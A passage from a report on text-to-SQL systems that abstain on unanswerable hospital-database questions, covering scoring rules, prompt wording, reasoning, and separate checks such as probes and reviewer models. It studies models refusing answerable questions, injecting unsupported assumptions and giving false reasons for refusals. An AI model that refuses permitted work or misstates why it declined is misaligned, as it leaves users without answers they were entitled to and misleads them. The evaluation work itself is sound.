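That estimate depends heavily on the grading, which treats all 31 failures as wrong queries. If only the 12 with SQL count as wrong and the other 19 count as abstentions, the score rises to 12. Three of the model's seven errors on answerable questions came from ambiguous wording. For example, one question asked how many days had passed since a patient's last stay in the discharge lounge. The reference query counted from the patient's arrival, while the model counted from the departure. If these three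 count as correct too, the score is 38. The same 200 replies can therefore score well below or well above refusing every question, but even the most generous grading leaves the model far behind the winner.

Song and colleagues used the original EHRSQL questions on an older database, so their scores are not comparable with the competition's. They tested five models as agents that could run several queries before answering. Only 3% of their test questions were unanswerable, so a system that refused every question would score 3. Their best unaided agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 8 at c = 1, −108 at c = 4 and −302 at c = 9. The prompt included a marker for refusing, `FINAL: null`, but GPT-4o still answered about a third of the unanswerable questions. It lost most of its points on answerable questions, since 46% of all the answers it gave were wrong.

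A separate program that withheld doubtful answers raised GPT-4o's score to 24 at a penalty of c = 1. At higher penalties, the program withheld nearly every answer, so the score was only 2 or 3, about what refusing every question would score. The agent was therefore not ready for use in a hospital that considers c = 9 the right penalty.

### What the score hides

A system that refuses a question it could have answered loses only the point for that question, but the refusal can do the user much more harm. An administrator who sees "the database cannot answer this" may wait two days for an analyst, or may conclude that the hospital does not record deaths after surgery and leave the figure out of the report. The scoring also gives a correct abstention as much credit as a correct answer, although only the answer gives the user a number.

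The score also penalizes all wrong queries equally. Reporting a mortality rate of 4% instead of 16% loses c points, and so does leaving one name off a list of patients. A query that the database rejects also loses c points, so the score doesn't distinguish visible failures from silent ones. Developers can avoid the penalty for rejected queries by turning every database error into an abstention, which raises the score without reducing the number of silent wrong answers.

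Changing c can change the ranking. In the EHRSQL competition, LTRC-IIITH wrote two fewer wrong queries than AIRI NLP and would overtake it at any penalty above 12. Saama Technologies, seventh in the official ranking, would pass both at penalties above 23 because it refused so many questions. At c = 100, a system that refused every question would outscore even the winner. Nobody has measured how many right answers it takes to offset a wrong one in a hospital, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* considers it impractical to set penalties by real harm, since the harm depends on the application and the users. For example, a count of incoming patients for the canteen would need a different penalty from a dose statistic for a ward.

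The share of unanswerable questions matters just as much. At c = 10, the hospital's system with the marker beats total refusal only if fewer than 17.5% of questions are unanswerable. If 5% were, it would score 30 and total refusal would score 5. The share also changed the outcome in tests reported in the first version of TrustSQL. At c = 10, the vote among queries beat total refusal on the answerable questions in ATIS, Advising and EHRSQL, scoring between 13 and 19 against 0. When equal numbers of unanswerable questions were added, it scored between 39 and 50 but lost to total refusal on all three collections. Few hospitals know their own share, because even a study of real users may not reveal it, as Wang and colleagues' sample of failed questions showed.

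Faulty reference answers do more harm here than in ordinary accuracy tests. If the reference is wrong and the model is right, the model loses the point and incurs the penalty, a difference of 11 points on that question at c = 10. Such errors are common. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, ddkang writes that SQL experts had reported 161 faulty examples in *BIRD Mini-Dev*, a small version of the BIRD benchmark, and that an automated checker then found more. Even with correct references, scores depend on how results are compared. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether two results meant the same thing, such as 90 and 90.0. By that standard, their program with GPT-4o scored 21 points higher at c = 1 than refusing every question would. Under exact matching, the lead shrank to 3 points at c = 1, and at c = 4 the system fell 11 points behind.

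Comparing results can also mark a wrong query as correct. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) warns that two queries with different meanings can agree by chance on one database. For example, a query that counts heart transplants and one that counts heart transplant patients return the same number if no patient has had more than one. The paper reports correct answers, refusals and wrong results separately instead of as a single score. If developers also split those figures by whether the question was answerable, a hospital could calculate a score using its own penalty for wrong answers and its own share of unanswerable questions.

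## How the wording of the instruction changes refusals and errors

Changing a sentence or two in the prompt can change how often a model refuses and how often it is wrong. For *PremiseSQL*, Lin and colleagues gave the same 3,600 questions to 16 models under three sets of instructions and collected 172,800 replies.

The sound questions come from the Spider and BIRD benchmarks, and there are 200 flawed versions for each of nine types of flaw. For eight types, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rewrote a sound question to contain exactly one flaw. For the ninth, the researchers kept the question but removed a part of the schema needed to answer it. Because each flawed question is paired with a sound one, a model cannot do well by refusing everything or by answering everything.

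Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed 15,192 rewritten questions and was told to reject any doubtful case. People then checked the questions that passed and approved 2,248, of which 1,600 went into the benchmark.

### Three prompts

Each prompt contains the schema and the question, and asks for a JSON reply in which the `sql` field may be null. The models therefore always had permission to decline, but the instructions around that permission differed:

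- With no warning, the prompt has only the usual request: "Generate SQL to answer the question."
- The mild warning reads: "The question may contain errors. You must assess its validity before answering." The usual request for SQL follows.
- The strongest prompt asserts a flaw: "The question is logically flawed and contains incorrect premises." It tells the model to examine the assumptions and explain the problem, and it never asks for SQL.

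The mild warning and the asserted flaw also come with the `is_valid` field. When the question is sound, the strongest prompt makes a false claim. Lin and colleagues included those cases to see whether models check the claim or go along with it.

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the replies to flawed questions. They recorded whether the model noticed a flaw and whether it described the right kind. They also gave each reply an abstention score, with 0 for a complete query, 1 for a partial or invalid one and 2 for no query, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The averages over all 16 models were:

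| | No warning | Mild warning | Flaw asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flawed questions:** flaw detected | 0.319 | 0.672 | 0.931 |
| Right kind of flaw described | 0.311 | 0.619 | 0.790 |
| Abstention score | 0.177 | 0.635 | 0.936 |
| **Sound questions:** SQL written | 0.988 | 0.903 | 0.523 |
| Question called valid | (not asked) | 0.826 | 0.321 |

Allowing the models to return null had little effect without a warning. The mild warning raised the abstention score by 46 points out of 100 and lowered the share of answerable questions that received SQL by 8.5 points. Telling the models that a question was flawed raised the abstention score by another 30 points but lowered the share of answerable questions that received SQL by 38 points, so the stronger wording mostly made the models refuse more questions, whether or not they were answerable.

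The high detection score under the strongest prompt is also weaker evidence of the models' ability than it seems. A model that agreed with any claim in the prompt would get a perfect detection score, and the models called only about a third of the sound questions valid.

### Some models follow the warning, others check it

The averages hide large differences between models. This table shows five of them, with the scores as percentages in the order no warning, mild warning, flaw asserted:

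| Model | Abstention score, flawed questions | SQL written, sound questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 → 51 → 73 | 98 → 97 → 79 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 28 → 69 → 97 | 100 → 96 → 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 14 → 71 → 93 | 100 → 100 → 94 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 → 91 → 98 | 94 → 46 → 15 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5 → 69 → 100 | 99 → 74 → 0.4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the 16 models at noticing flaws without a warning, but it still missed just over half of them. The mild warning raised its detection rate to 67%, but its abstention score reached only 51%. It often described the problem but still wrote a query.

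DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest abstention score under the mild warning, but it also refused many sound questions. A developer who tested only flawed questions would miss this and probably choose it. If 20 of every 100 questions were flawed, DeepSeek V3.2 would refuse about 62 at these rates, 44 of them sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would refuse about 15, fewer than one of them sound, but it would also answer six of the flawed questions.

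Gemini also did best when the prompt falsely claimed that a question was flawed. It still wrote SQL for 94% of the sound questions, whereas Qwen3.5-397B did so for only about seven out of 1,800. For example, Qwen refused to answer "How many tweets have been posted on Wednesday?" on the grounds that the schema didn't show whether the table's `Weekday` column used full day names or abbreviations. The objection was fair, but a lookup query would have settled it.

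Newer models detected more flaws without a warning. The rate rose from 26% for GPT-5.4 to 42% for GPT-6.1-Sol, and from 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 49% for Claude Opus 5.5. Under the mild warning, however, the two GPT models did not differ significantly, and when the prompt asserted a flaw, GPT-5.4 detected more. Larger models were not consistently better either. The smallest of three Qwen3.5 models, with 35 billion parameters, detected more flaws under the mild warning than the versions with 122 and 397 billion. Developers who change models should test the prompt again, because a warning that suits one model can make another refuse half of all good questions.

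### Which flaws the models notice

The type of flaw mattered about as much as the wording. These are the averages for all 16 models under the mild warning:

| Type of flaw | Example | Detected | Abstention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the question | An episode that both won and lost the same award | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Conflict with the schema | An actor's email address, which no table holds | 0.92 | 0.88 |
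| Not expressible in SQL | The number of tweets people will post next Wednesday | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Outside knowledge | Films with an Oscar nomination, in a database without nominations | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Semantic gap | A user's "impactful" reviews | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Missing constraint | Coin prices on "that day", with no day given | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Missing schema element | A character's powers, after the researchers removed the data on powers | 0.59 | 0.57 |
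| Ambiguity | "What are all the titles?", where songs and albums both have titles | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Unclear intent | "The situation" with some users' followers | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The one-year mortality question is probably a semantic gap, like the question about serious allergies, because the schema has a related column that doesn't hold what the user wants. If so, a typical model with a mild warning would still write a query about three times in ten. The hospital's comment on `mortality_status` should lower that rate, because it explicitly rules out the wrong reading.

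Models noticed 92% of conflicts with the schema but only 59% of missing schema elements, which is odd because in both cases the schema lacks something the query needs. The researchers created the two groups differently. For a conflict, GPT-5.1 added a request that the schema clearly does not support, such as one for an email address. For a missing element, the researchers started from an ordinary question and hid some of the tables or columns that its correct query uses (30% of them in the published example). The remaining tables and columns may be enough to write a query that looks right, and in some cases one that is right. These 200 questions also did not go through the review that the others did, so a few may be mislabeled.

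Even so, this group most resembles a schema linker's mistakes. An abstention score of 0.57 suggests that when a linker drops a needed column, models given a mild warning would write a query about four times in ten.

Models struggle with ambiguity in other studies too. Sullutrone and colleagues explained to ten models what an ambiguous question is, and the models still called about half of the ambiguous questions answerable. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found the same weakness in six models that plan a robot's actions from a picture and an instruction. They abstained in 41.3% of cases when the object in the instruction was absent, but in only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object. Ambiguity is harder to detect because the model still finds an object that matches the instruction, which it can't do when the object is absent.

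Many of the flawed questions in *PremiseSQL* are not unanswerable by the formal definitions. Questions that are ambiguous, have unclear intent or lack constraints allow several valid queries, so the best reply would be to ask for clarification. An empty table is arguably the correct answer to a question that contradicts itself. When asked for the episode that both won and lost the award, GPT-6.1-Sol wrote a query for episodes with both results, which would presumably have returned an empty table. The graders counted this as a failure. The remaining five types are closer to strictly unanswerable, and their abstention score under the mild warning averages 0.77, compared with 0.635 for all types.

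### How a flawed question becomes a query

Lin and colleagues also examined how models work around a flaw. They sampled 8,000 failures, 500 from each model, and had GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 label each independently. A label counted only if both assigned it. The sample excludes failures involving missing schema elements and replies that correctly identified the flaw but answered anyway.

In 72.6% of the failures, the model injected an assumption, such as a value, threshold, definition or substitute column that neither the question nor the schema supports. Claude Sonnet 4.6's query for serious allergies and the query for one-year mortality both rest on such assumptions. In another 10.8%, the model misread the evidence it had, for instance by treating a few sample rows as the whole table. Models seldom reworked a contradiction into something a query could satisfy (1.4%) or dropped a condition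 (0.9%).

Assumptions fell from 81% of failures without a warning to 31% when the prompt asserted a flaw, while misread evidence rose from 1.5% to 58%. Models nearly always declined under that prompt, the strongest one, but a refusal still counted as a failure if it gave the wrong reason. Many of these failures were probably refusals with a false explanation rather than new wrong queries. For example, a model might deny that a column exists when the schema lists it. An administrator who reads such an explanation might report that data is missing when it isn't.

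### Outcomes for 100 questions

Half of the questions in *PremiseSQL* are flawed, which is surely more than a hospital would see. The published figures allow a rough estimate for a more plausible mix of 80 sound questions and 20 flawed ones. Lin and colleagues ran the models' queries for 1,726 of the sound questions and compared the results with those of the reference queries. The results matched for 71.3% of these questions without a warning, 65.2% with the mild warning and 39.9% with the asserted flaw. For flawed questions, the estimate treats the abstention score as the share the model refused.

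| Per 100 questions | No warning | Mild warning | Flaw asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: right result | 57 | 52 | 32 |
| Sound: wrong query | 22 | 20 | 10 |
| Sound: false refusal | 1 | 8 | 38 |
| Flawed: wrong query | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Flawed: correct abstention | 4 | 13 | 19 |
| **All wrong queries** | **38** | **27** | **11** |

Silent wrong answers fall from about 38 to 27 to 11, and right answers fall from 57 to 52 to 32. Treating the abstention score as a rate makes little difference, at least for the two prompts with a warning. Their scores average 0.786, and the counts that Lin and colleagues published imply that 78.3% of the replies contained no SQL. The totals for silent wrong answers are somewhat too high because they include queries that the database would reject and right answers that faulty reference queries mark as wrong, a known problem in BIRD.

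The mild warning seems worthwhile on this mix, since it removes 11 wrong answers and loses only five right ones. It becomes less worthwhile as flawed questions become rarer. If only 5 questions in 100 were flawed, the warning would remove between four and five wrong answers and lose about six right ones. Asserting a flaw is harder to defend, because it removes 16 more wrong answers than the mild warning but loses 20 more right ones, and the assertion is false for four questions out of five.

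Most of the wrong answers that remain after a warning are to answerable questions (20 of 27 under the mild warning and 10 of 11 under the strongest prompt). In these cases the database holds the answer but the model writes a faulty query, so a better rule for declining would not help much. Of the queries the models wrote for answerable questions, 72.2% were correct both with and without the mild warning. This suggests that the models refused questions they would have got right as readily as those they would have got wrong.

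Refusing every question would score higher on reliability than all three prompts if the penalty for a wrong query were more than about 2.7 points. This threshold is based on the average of 16 models that received a bare schema and no examples. A hospital with a good model and a careful prompt should do better.

### The rule that the experiment left out

None of the three prompts in *PremiseSQL* lists the cases in which the model should decline, as the hospital's rule does. They permit null without explaining when to use it, and the mild warning mentions only "errors", which could lead a model to look for typing mistakes or contradictions before missing data. Saxer and colleagues gave their model such rules, but their experiment varied the examples, not the rules.

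The design also makes it hard to tell which change had which effect. The mild warning was added together with the `is_valid` field, and having to fill in that field may itself have made models more careful. The strongest prompt both says there is a flaw and omits the request for SQL, so some models that returned null for a sound question may have been following its instruction to explain a problem. Each condition had only one wording, so the effect of paraphrasing is unknown.

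Using language models as graders is a smaller concern than whether the questions are realistic. Two people graded 2,160 of the replies and agreed closely with both grader models. Removing each grader's verdicts on its own replies changed the averages by less than 0.001. However, GPT-5.1 wrote most of the flaws as instructed, and the strict review kept the clear cases. Real users' flawed questions are probably less clear-cut, and models may miss more of them. Some of the sound questions may also deserve a refusal, because Wang, Li and colleagues found unanswerable questions in BIRD.

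The best evidence on rules that name abstention comes from another field. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave programming agents 200 bug reports about bugs that somebody had already fixed. The correct response was to leave the program alone. They compared four instructions, and this is how often two of the models made no unnecessary change:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
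|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or abstain | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to check first made no difference to one model and made the other worse. Abstention rose only when the instruction also presented abstaining as an acceptable outcome. Both models still fixed real bugs about as often as before. By analogy, telling a model to "check the schema carefully" in a database prompt would not be enough without also telling it what to do when the check fails.

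The same instruction increased errors on harder cases, where the program contained a faulty repair by a weaker model and the agents should have kept working. With the bug report alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code as it was in 71% of cases, and the option to abstain raised this to 81%. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77% to 94%. A text-to-SQL model might similarly flag a question as unanswerable when the database can answer it only indirectly, for example through two unusual joins. However, the size of these effects may not carry over, because programming agents can test whether a bug exists, while a model that writes SQL usually has no such test.

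A rule with a condition and a fixed phrase has also worked for general questions. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, on subjects from medicine to mathematics. They tried a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question, which told the model to reply "I don't know" if there was too little evidence for an answer and to ask for clarification if the question was underspecified. Models abstained more often when they should have, and the share of abstentions that were justified hardly fell. That share depends on how common unanswerable questions are, so in a hospital where they are rare, the same behaviour would lead to a higher proportion of false refusals.

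An instruction can also make models decline too often. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested models on questions about the video game Minecraft, using software that supplied passages from a wiki. A prompt taken from an earlier benchmark restricted the models to those passages and led them to decline many questions they should have answered. The hospital's prompt has a similar restriction, so a developer should also test it on answerable questions.

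### Whether reasoning helps

Many current models are reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before the answer. One might expect this to help with unanswerable questions, because the steps give the model room to notice that something is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues found the opposite. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them:

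| | Accuracy on answerable questions | Share of unanswerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The training made both models slightly more accurate, but correct refusals fell by an average of 24 percentage points. The models' reasoning often included justified doubts about whether a problem could be answered. In one problem about a ladder sliding down a wall, the researchers had removed the ladder's length. The s1.1 model's reasoning included several mentions of the missing length, but the model then tried 5 metres, because textbook problems often use that figure, and did not abstain. Injected assumptions like this are also the main type of failure in *PremiseSQL*.

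Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards are the cause. Reasoning training typically uses problems with a definite answer that software can check, so a model gets no reward for pointing out that a problem has no answer. When they followed the Tülu family of models through its training, abstention dropped at exactly this stage. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and one reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, refused nearly as many unanswerable questions as GPT-4o (0.66 against 0.69). A language model with 88% accuracy graded the responses, so the scores may contain errors, but probably not enough to explain a 24-point gap.

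In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on newer small and medium-sized models from six families, warning them in the prompt that information might be missing. The reasoning versions were still better at answering than at abstaining, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining. The reasoning models usually identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on. The warning alone was evidently not enough, but when the researchers trained four of the reasoning models with a reward for stopping at that point, abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

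*DeclineCraft* offers the cleanest comparison because 13 of its models can run with reasoning on or off. Without the wiki passages, turning reasoning on significantly lowered correct abstention for eight models, by an average of 14 points, and raised it for none. Most of the lost abstentions became denials. For example, when asked about copper horse armor, which the game's makers added after the model was trained, Qwen3 32B answered that the item did not exist and would therefore give 0 armor points. With the passages in the prompt, the effect of reasoning varied by model. A text-to-SQL prompt is more like this second case because it includes the schema, so the large drops seen without the passages may not apply.

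Raising a model's reasoning effort has not helped much either. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, higher reasoning settings made the GPT-5.4 models abstain less. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect for GPT-5.4 mini on the repaired bugs, where its abstention rate was 61.5% at the lowest setting and 65.8% at the highest. Changing the instruction had shifted the same model's abstention rate by 28 points.

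None of these experiments involved SQL. Lin and colleagues also ran every model at its default settings, so their results cannot separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between models. A hospital that pays for extra reasoning will probably get better queries for its answerable questions. To find out how it affects unanswerable ones, the hospital would have to run the same set of them at a low and a high reasoning setting and count how often the model writes SQL at each.

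## Checks that do not rely on the model's written reply

The model that misreads a question also decides whether to return the marker. If it takes `mortality_status` for one-year mortality, it sees no missing column and has no reason to reply `CANNOT_ANSWER`. A separate check can catch this only if it tends to fail on different questions from the model. Researchers have tried such checks before, during and after the writing of the query:

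| Check | When it acts | What it reads | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question classifier | Before | Question and schema | One model call |
| Probe | Before | The model's internal numbers | About 2 ms |
| Monitor for schema linking | During | The linking model's internal numbers | Small classifiers, sometimes a person's time |
| Confidence score | After | Probabilities of the words in the query | Almost nothing |
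| Agreement | After | Results of several models' queries | A model call and a query for each extra model |
| Review | After | Question, schema, query and result | One or more model calls |

Developers can also train the model itself to decline.

### Before the model writes

A question classifier labels each question, and the system writes a query only if the label is "answerable". One classifier in *SCARE*, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, recognized 93% of unanswerable questions but also rejected 19% of the answerable questions for which another model had already written a correct query. Because this classifier is also a language model that relies on the names in the schema, it can make the same mistake as the model that writes the SQL.

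LatentRefusal, the method of Ren and colleagues, doesn't ask a model for a verdict. It works in four steps:

1. An open model reads the schema and the question. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state.
2. A probe, which is a small neural network with 19 million parameters, takes the hidden states from one middle layer. Part of it learns to tone down irrelevant tokens, because a long schema can drown out the few that show a mismatch.
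3. The probe averages what remains and returns p, its estimate of the probability that the database can answer the question.
4. If p is below a threshold τ, the software refuses. Otherwise the model starts to write.

Training changes only the probe. About 300 questions that people have labelled answerable or unanswerable are enough to train it, which takes ten minutes on one data-centre GPU. The developer then chooses τ using a separate set of labelled questions. A hospital could, for instance, choose the highest τ at which the system refuses no more than 5% of answerable questions.

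Averaged over four datasets, the probe's F1 score was 88.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and 88.8% on Qwen3 8B. The prompted baseline, DeepSeek-Chat, scored 83.2%, but it is a different model and was given no labelled examples, while the probe was trained on each dataset separately. One of the datasets tests reading comprehension and involves no database. On the other three, the probe led by about seven points on average.

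Comparing methods within the same model gives a better measure of the value of a separate check. When Ren and colleagues asked the two small models for a true-or-false verdict and used the probability of "true" as a score, F1 was only about 68%, roughly 20 points lower than with the check on hidden states. The hidden states evidently held information that the models' verdicts did not use, although some of the gain must come from the labelled data used to train the check.

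The F1 scores also hide a large error. On TriageSQL, the probe on Qwen3 had 77.2% precision, 99.8% recall and 85.0% accuracy, which together imply that it misclassified about 30% of either the answerable or the unanswerable questions. Ren and colleagues don't state which, but they label "answerable" as the positive class in training. If they scored the probe the same way, it classified about 30% of the unanswerable questions as answerable.

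Ren and colleagues found that the probe is sometimes too confident when a column has a similar name but the wrong meaning, as in the hospital's case. For example, the database may have a revenue column when the question asks for gross profit. The probe also cannot detect faulty SQL, because it runs before the model writes the query.

The probe adds only 2 ms because the model has to read the prompt anyway. Commercial models generally don't expose their hidden states, so a hospital that uses one would have to run a small open model as a gate in front of it. Reading the prompt and running the probe took 54 ms on an A100 GPU. The published scores should still apply, since they measure only the gate. However, the hospital would need its own labelled questions, because a probe trained in one domain needs retraining for another.

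### While the model links the schema

In *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) monitor schema linking, the step of listing the tables and columns that a question needs. They trained DeepSeek-7B, a small open model, to do this. A branching point is the first token that departs from the correct list. More than 90% of the faulty lists had only one or two branching points, and the model could continue correctly once the researchers supplied the right token.

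Token probabilities did not reveal these mistakes, because after training the model assigned nearly 100% probability to its choices whether they were right or wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore trained small classifiers on the hidden states, one for each layer, to predict whether the current token is a branching point. They combined the five best classifiers.

Their statistical guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a method for turning a classifier's scores into sets of labels with a known error rate. Each classifier returns a set that contains "branching point", "no branching point" or both. The researchers chose a cutoff on held-out examples so that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, or 90% at their setting of α = 0.1.

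The guarantee for a majority vote is weaker. On average, at most a share α of the sets miss the true label. The vote fails only if at least half of them miss it, and by Markov's inequality the chance of that is at most α ÷ ½ = 2α. The combined guarantee is therefore 1 − 2α, or 80% when α is 10%.

The guarantee covers token labels on average across all tokens, but not the finished SQL. It assumes that new questions resemble the held-out ones, though a looser version allows for some difference. Since nearly all tokens are correct, the guarantee could hold even if the classifiers missed most branching points. In the experiments, however, the share of branching points they detected stayed above the guaranteed level.

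When the monitor raises a warning, the system can stop, consult a second model or ask a person. On BIRD, the linker alone found exactly the right tables for 79.7% of questions. The three responses changed this as follows:

| Response to a warning | Questions stopped or referred | Needlessly | Right tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 31.9% | 12.8% | 98.9% of the rest |
| Stop only if a second model agrees | 13.1% | 2.2% | 90.8% of the rest |
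| Ask a person | 32.6% | 13.7% | 96.9% of all |

The last row includes warnings about columns as well as tables. The system asks the person whether a certain table is relevant and, if not, which one is, so the person doesn't write any SQL. In a small user study, ten students who had never used SQL helped the system find the right tables for 96.2% of questions, compared with 98.3% for ten who knew it.

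With a person's help, DeepSeek-7B's execution accuracy on BIRD was 64.7%, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method using the same model. Perfect linking would have raised it only to 66.2%, so about a third of the queries were wrong for other reasons, which this check cannot detect.

All the test questions had answers. For the one-year mortality question, the linker could name only tables that exist, so the system might ask the administrator whether `surgery_records` is relevant. The correct answer is yes, and the model would then write the query that returns 4%. If the administrator said no, the system would ask for the correct table without offering "none" as an option. A hospital would have to add that option and also train the classifiers on unanswerable questions.

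### Confidence in the finished query

A model chooses each token from a list of candidates with probabilities that add up to 1. Entropy measures how widely it spreads them:

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy H of the model's probabilities for the next token is 0.69 when two columns are equally likely and 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 99%. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Somov and Tutubalina, 2025) scored most queries by their highest token entropy, on the view that a query is only as reliable as its least certain token. For a system built on GPT-4, which did not expose the full probabilities, it averaged the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens.

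They then tried three rules for withholding queries with a poor score. Averaged over five models and four test sets, the best rule withheld 80% of the wrong queries, but the share of questions answered correctly fell from about 62% to 25%. Three of the test sets deliberately differed from the training data, with new databases or query structures.

The method worked much better on hospital records, where the test data resembled the training data more closely. The extended version of *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* reports that one rule caught 72% of the errors of T5-3B, an older Google model, and lowered the share of right answers only from 71.2% to 69.5%. But on the same data, the rule withheld every query that Llama 3 8B wrote, so a developer has to fit the rule to each model and check it on labelled questions.

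Somov and Tutubalina also found that their scores caught queries for unanswerable questions more often than faulty queries for answerable ones, so a confidence score would complement a marker well. However, the score only measures how uncertain the model is, and the model would probably write `mortality_status` with near certainty because no other column in the hospital's schema has "mortality" in its name. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, describes refinements that give more weight to joins and conditions and less to formatting, but they would not help here.

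### Agreement among several models

*PromptMind Team at EHRSQL-2024* (Gundabathula and Kolar, 2024) describes the system that came second in the EHRSQL 2024 competition. The team gave the same prompt to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained on the competition's data. The prompt allowed the models to return the marker "null" if the question "cannot be answered", and included the most similar questions from the training data with their queries. The team ran the queries the models wrote and accepted a result only if the models agreed on it.

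They also published scores for each model alone, so the effect of adding agreement to a marker can be worked out in the same way as for the competition's ranking:

| System | Wrong queries | False refusals (of 934) | Score at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56 | 78 | 40.5 |
| Trained GPT-3.5 | 76 | 63 | 23.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82 | 47 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4 and Claude agree | 22 | 158 | 65.7 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agree | 15 | 162 | 72.0 |
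| GPT-3.5 and Claude agree | 14 | 160 | 73.1 |
| All three agree | 9 | 194 | 74.9 |

Requiring all three to agree removed 47 wrong queries and added 116 false refusals compared with GPT-4 alone. This raises the reliability score whenever the penalty for a wrong query is more than about 1.5 points.

GPT-4 returned the marker for 222 of the 233 unanswerable questions, so only 11 of its 56 wrong queries were for unanswerable questions. The other 45 were faulty queries for answerable questions, which a marker isn't meant to catch. The agreement check must therefore have removed mostly those 45. The marker may also have worked well here partly because unanswerable questions in this kind of data have recognizable wording.

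Checking whether models agree fails when they share a mistake. If the three models had erred independently, all three would be expected to write a wrong query for fewer than one question in the whole test. They agreed on nine wrong results, although a few of those may reflect faulty reference queries. GPT-4 and Claude, which had not been trained on the competition's data, shared more errors with each other than either did with GPT-3.5, which had. For the one-year mortality question, three models given the same misleading column name could easily all return 4%.

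### Review by a second model

A reviewer has more information than a classifier because it also receives the query and its result. *SCARE* tests reviewers on 4,200 cases from three hospital databases. Each case has a question and a query from one of seven text-to-SQL models. The cases fall into four equal groups: answerable questions with a correct query, answerable questions with a wrong query, ambiguous questions, and unanswerable questions. The reviewer must keep the query, correct it, or label the question ambiguous or unanswerable.

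These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with three procedures. A spoiled query is a correct one that the reviewer changed into a wrong one.

| | Classifier first, then review | Single review | Review with the classifier's verdict and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct query: spoiled | 0.9% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Correct query: refused | 18.7% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Wrong query: corrected | 42.5% | 49.6% | 53.8% |
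| Wrong query: still wrong | 35.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Unanswerable question recognized | 93.0% | 70.7% | 86.8% |
| Ambiguous question recognized | 36.4% | 31.6% | 39.0% |

The classifier was more useful when its verdict was advisory than when it was binding. When the reviewer saw the verdict and the reasons for it but could overrule them, false refusals nearly disappeared and most of the gain on unanswerable questions remained.

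Models vary widely in how often they spoil correct queries when used as reviewers. In a single review, GPT-5 mini spoiled 3.6% of them, Llama 3.3 70B 38% and Qwen3-32B 42%. Adding a second prompt that checked the reviewer's output and sent it back for another attempt cut the rates for Llama and Qwen to about 2% and 1%. A hospital that adds a small open model as a reviewer without this second check could lose a large share of its correct queries.

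Missing columns were harder to detect than the overall figures suggest. The single review recognized 98% of small talk but only 54% of the missing columns that the researchers had invented to sound plausible. Reviewers also tried to fix queries that had no correct version. For example, given the question "Albumin?" and a query that returned nothing, a model might rewrite the query to return the word "albumin" from a list of laboratory tests.

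The equal groups are useful for diagnosis, but real traffic is not split equally. The system in the earlier example always writes a query and, per 100 questions, gives 72 right results and 28 wrong ones, 20 of them for unanswerable questions. Adding a reviewer with the rates in the last column would leave about 73 right results and at most seven wrong ones, with about two answerable questions refused. This estimate is probably optimistic for the hospital, because reviewers do worst on columns that are plausible but unsuitable.

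### Training a model on refusals

The winners of the EHRSQL 2024 competition trained their model to use the marker. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *LG AI Research & KAIST at EHRSQL 2024*, first trained GPT-3.5 on the competition's training questions, with the reply "null" for the unanswerable ones. There were only 450 of those, so the team made more:

1. They ran the trained model on the development and test questions, which came without answers.
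2. They treated every question that received "null" as unanswerable. Such guessed labels are called pseudo-labels.
3. They added these questions to the training data and trained the model again.

The team then applied two filters. One rejected queries whose highest token entropy exceeded a threshold set from the expected share of unanswerable questions. The other rejected queries that caused an error or returned no results.

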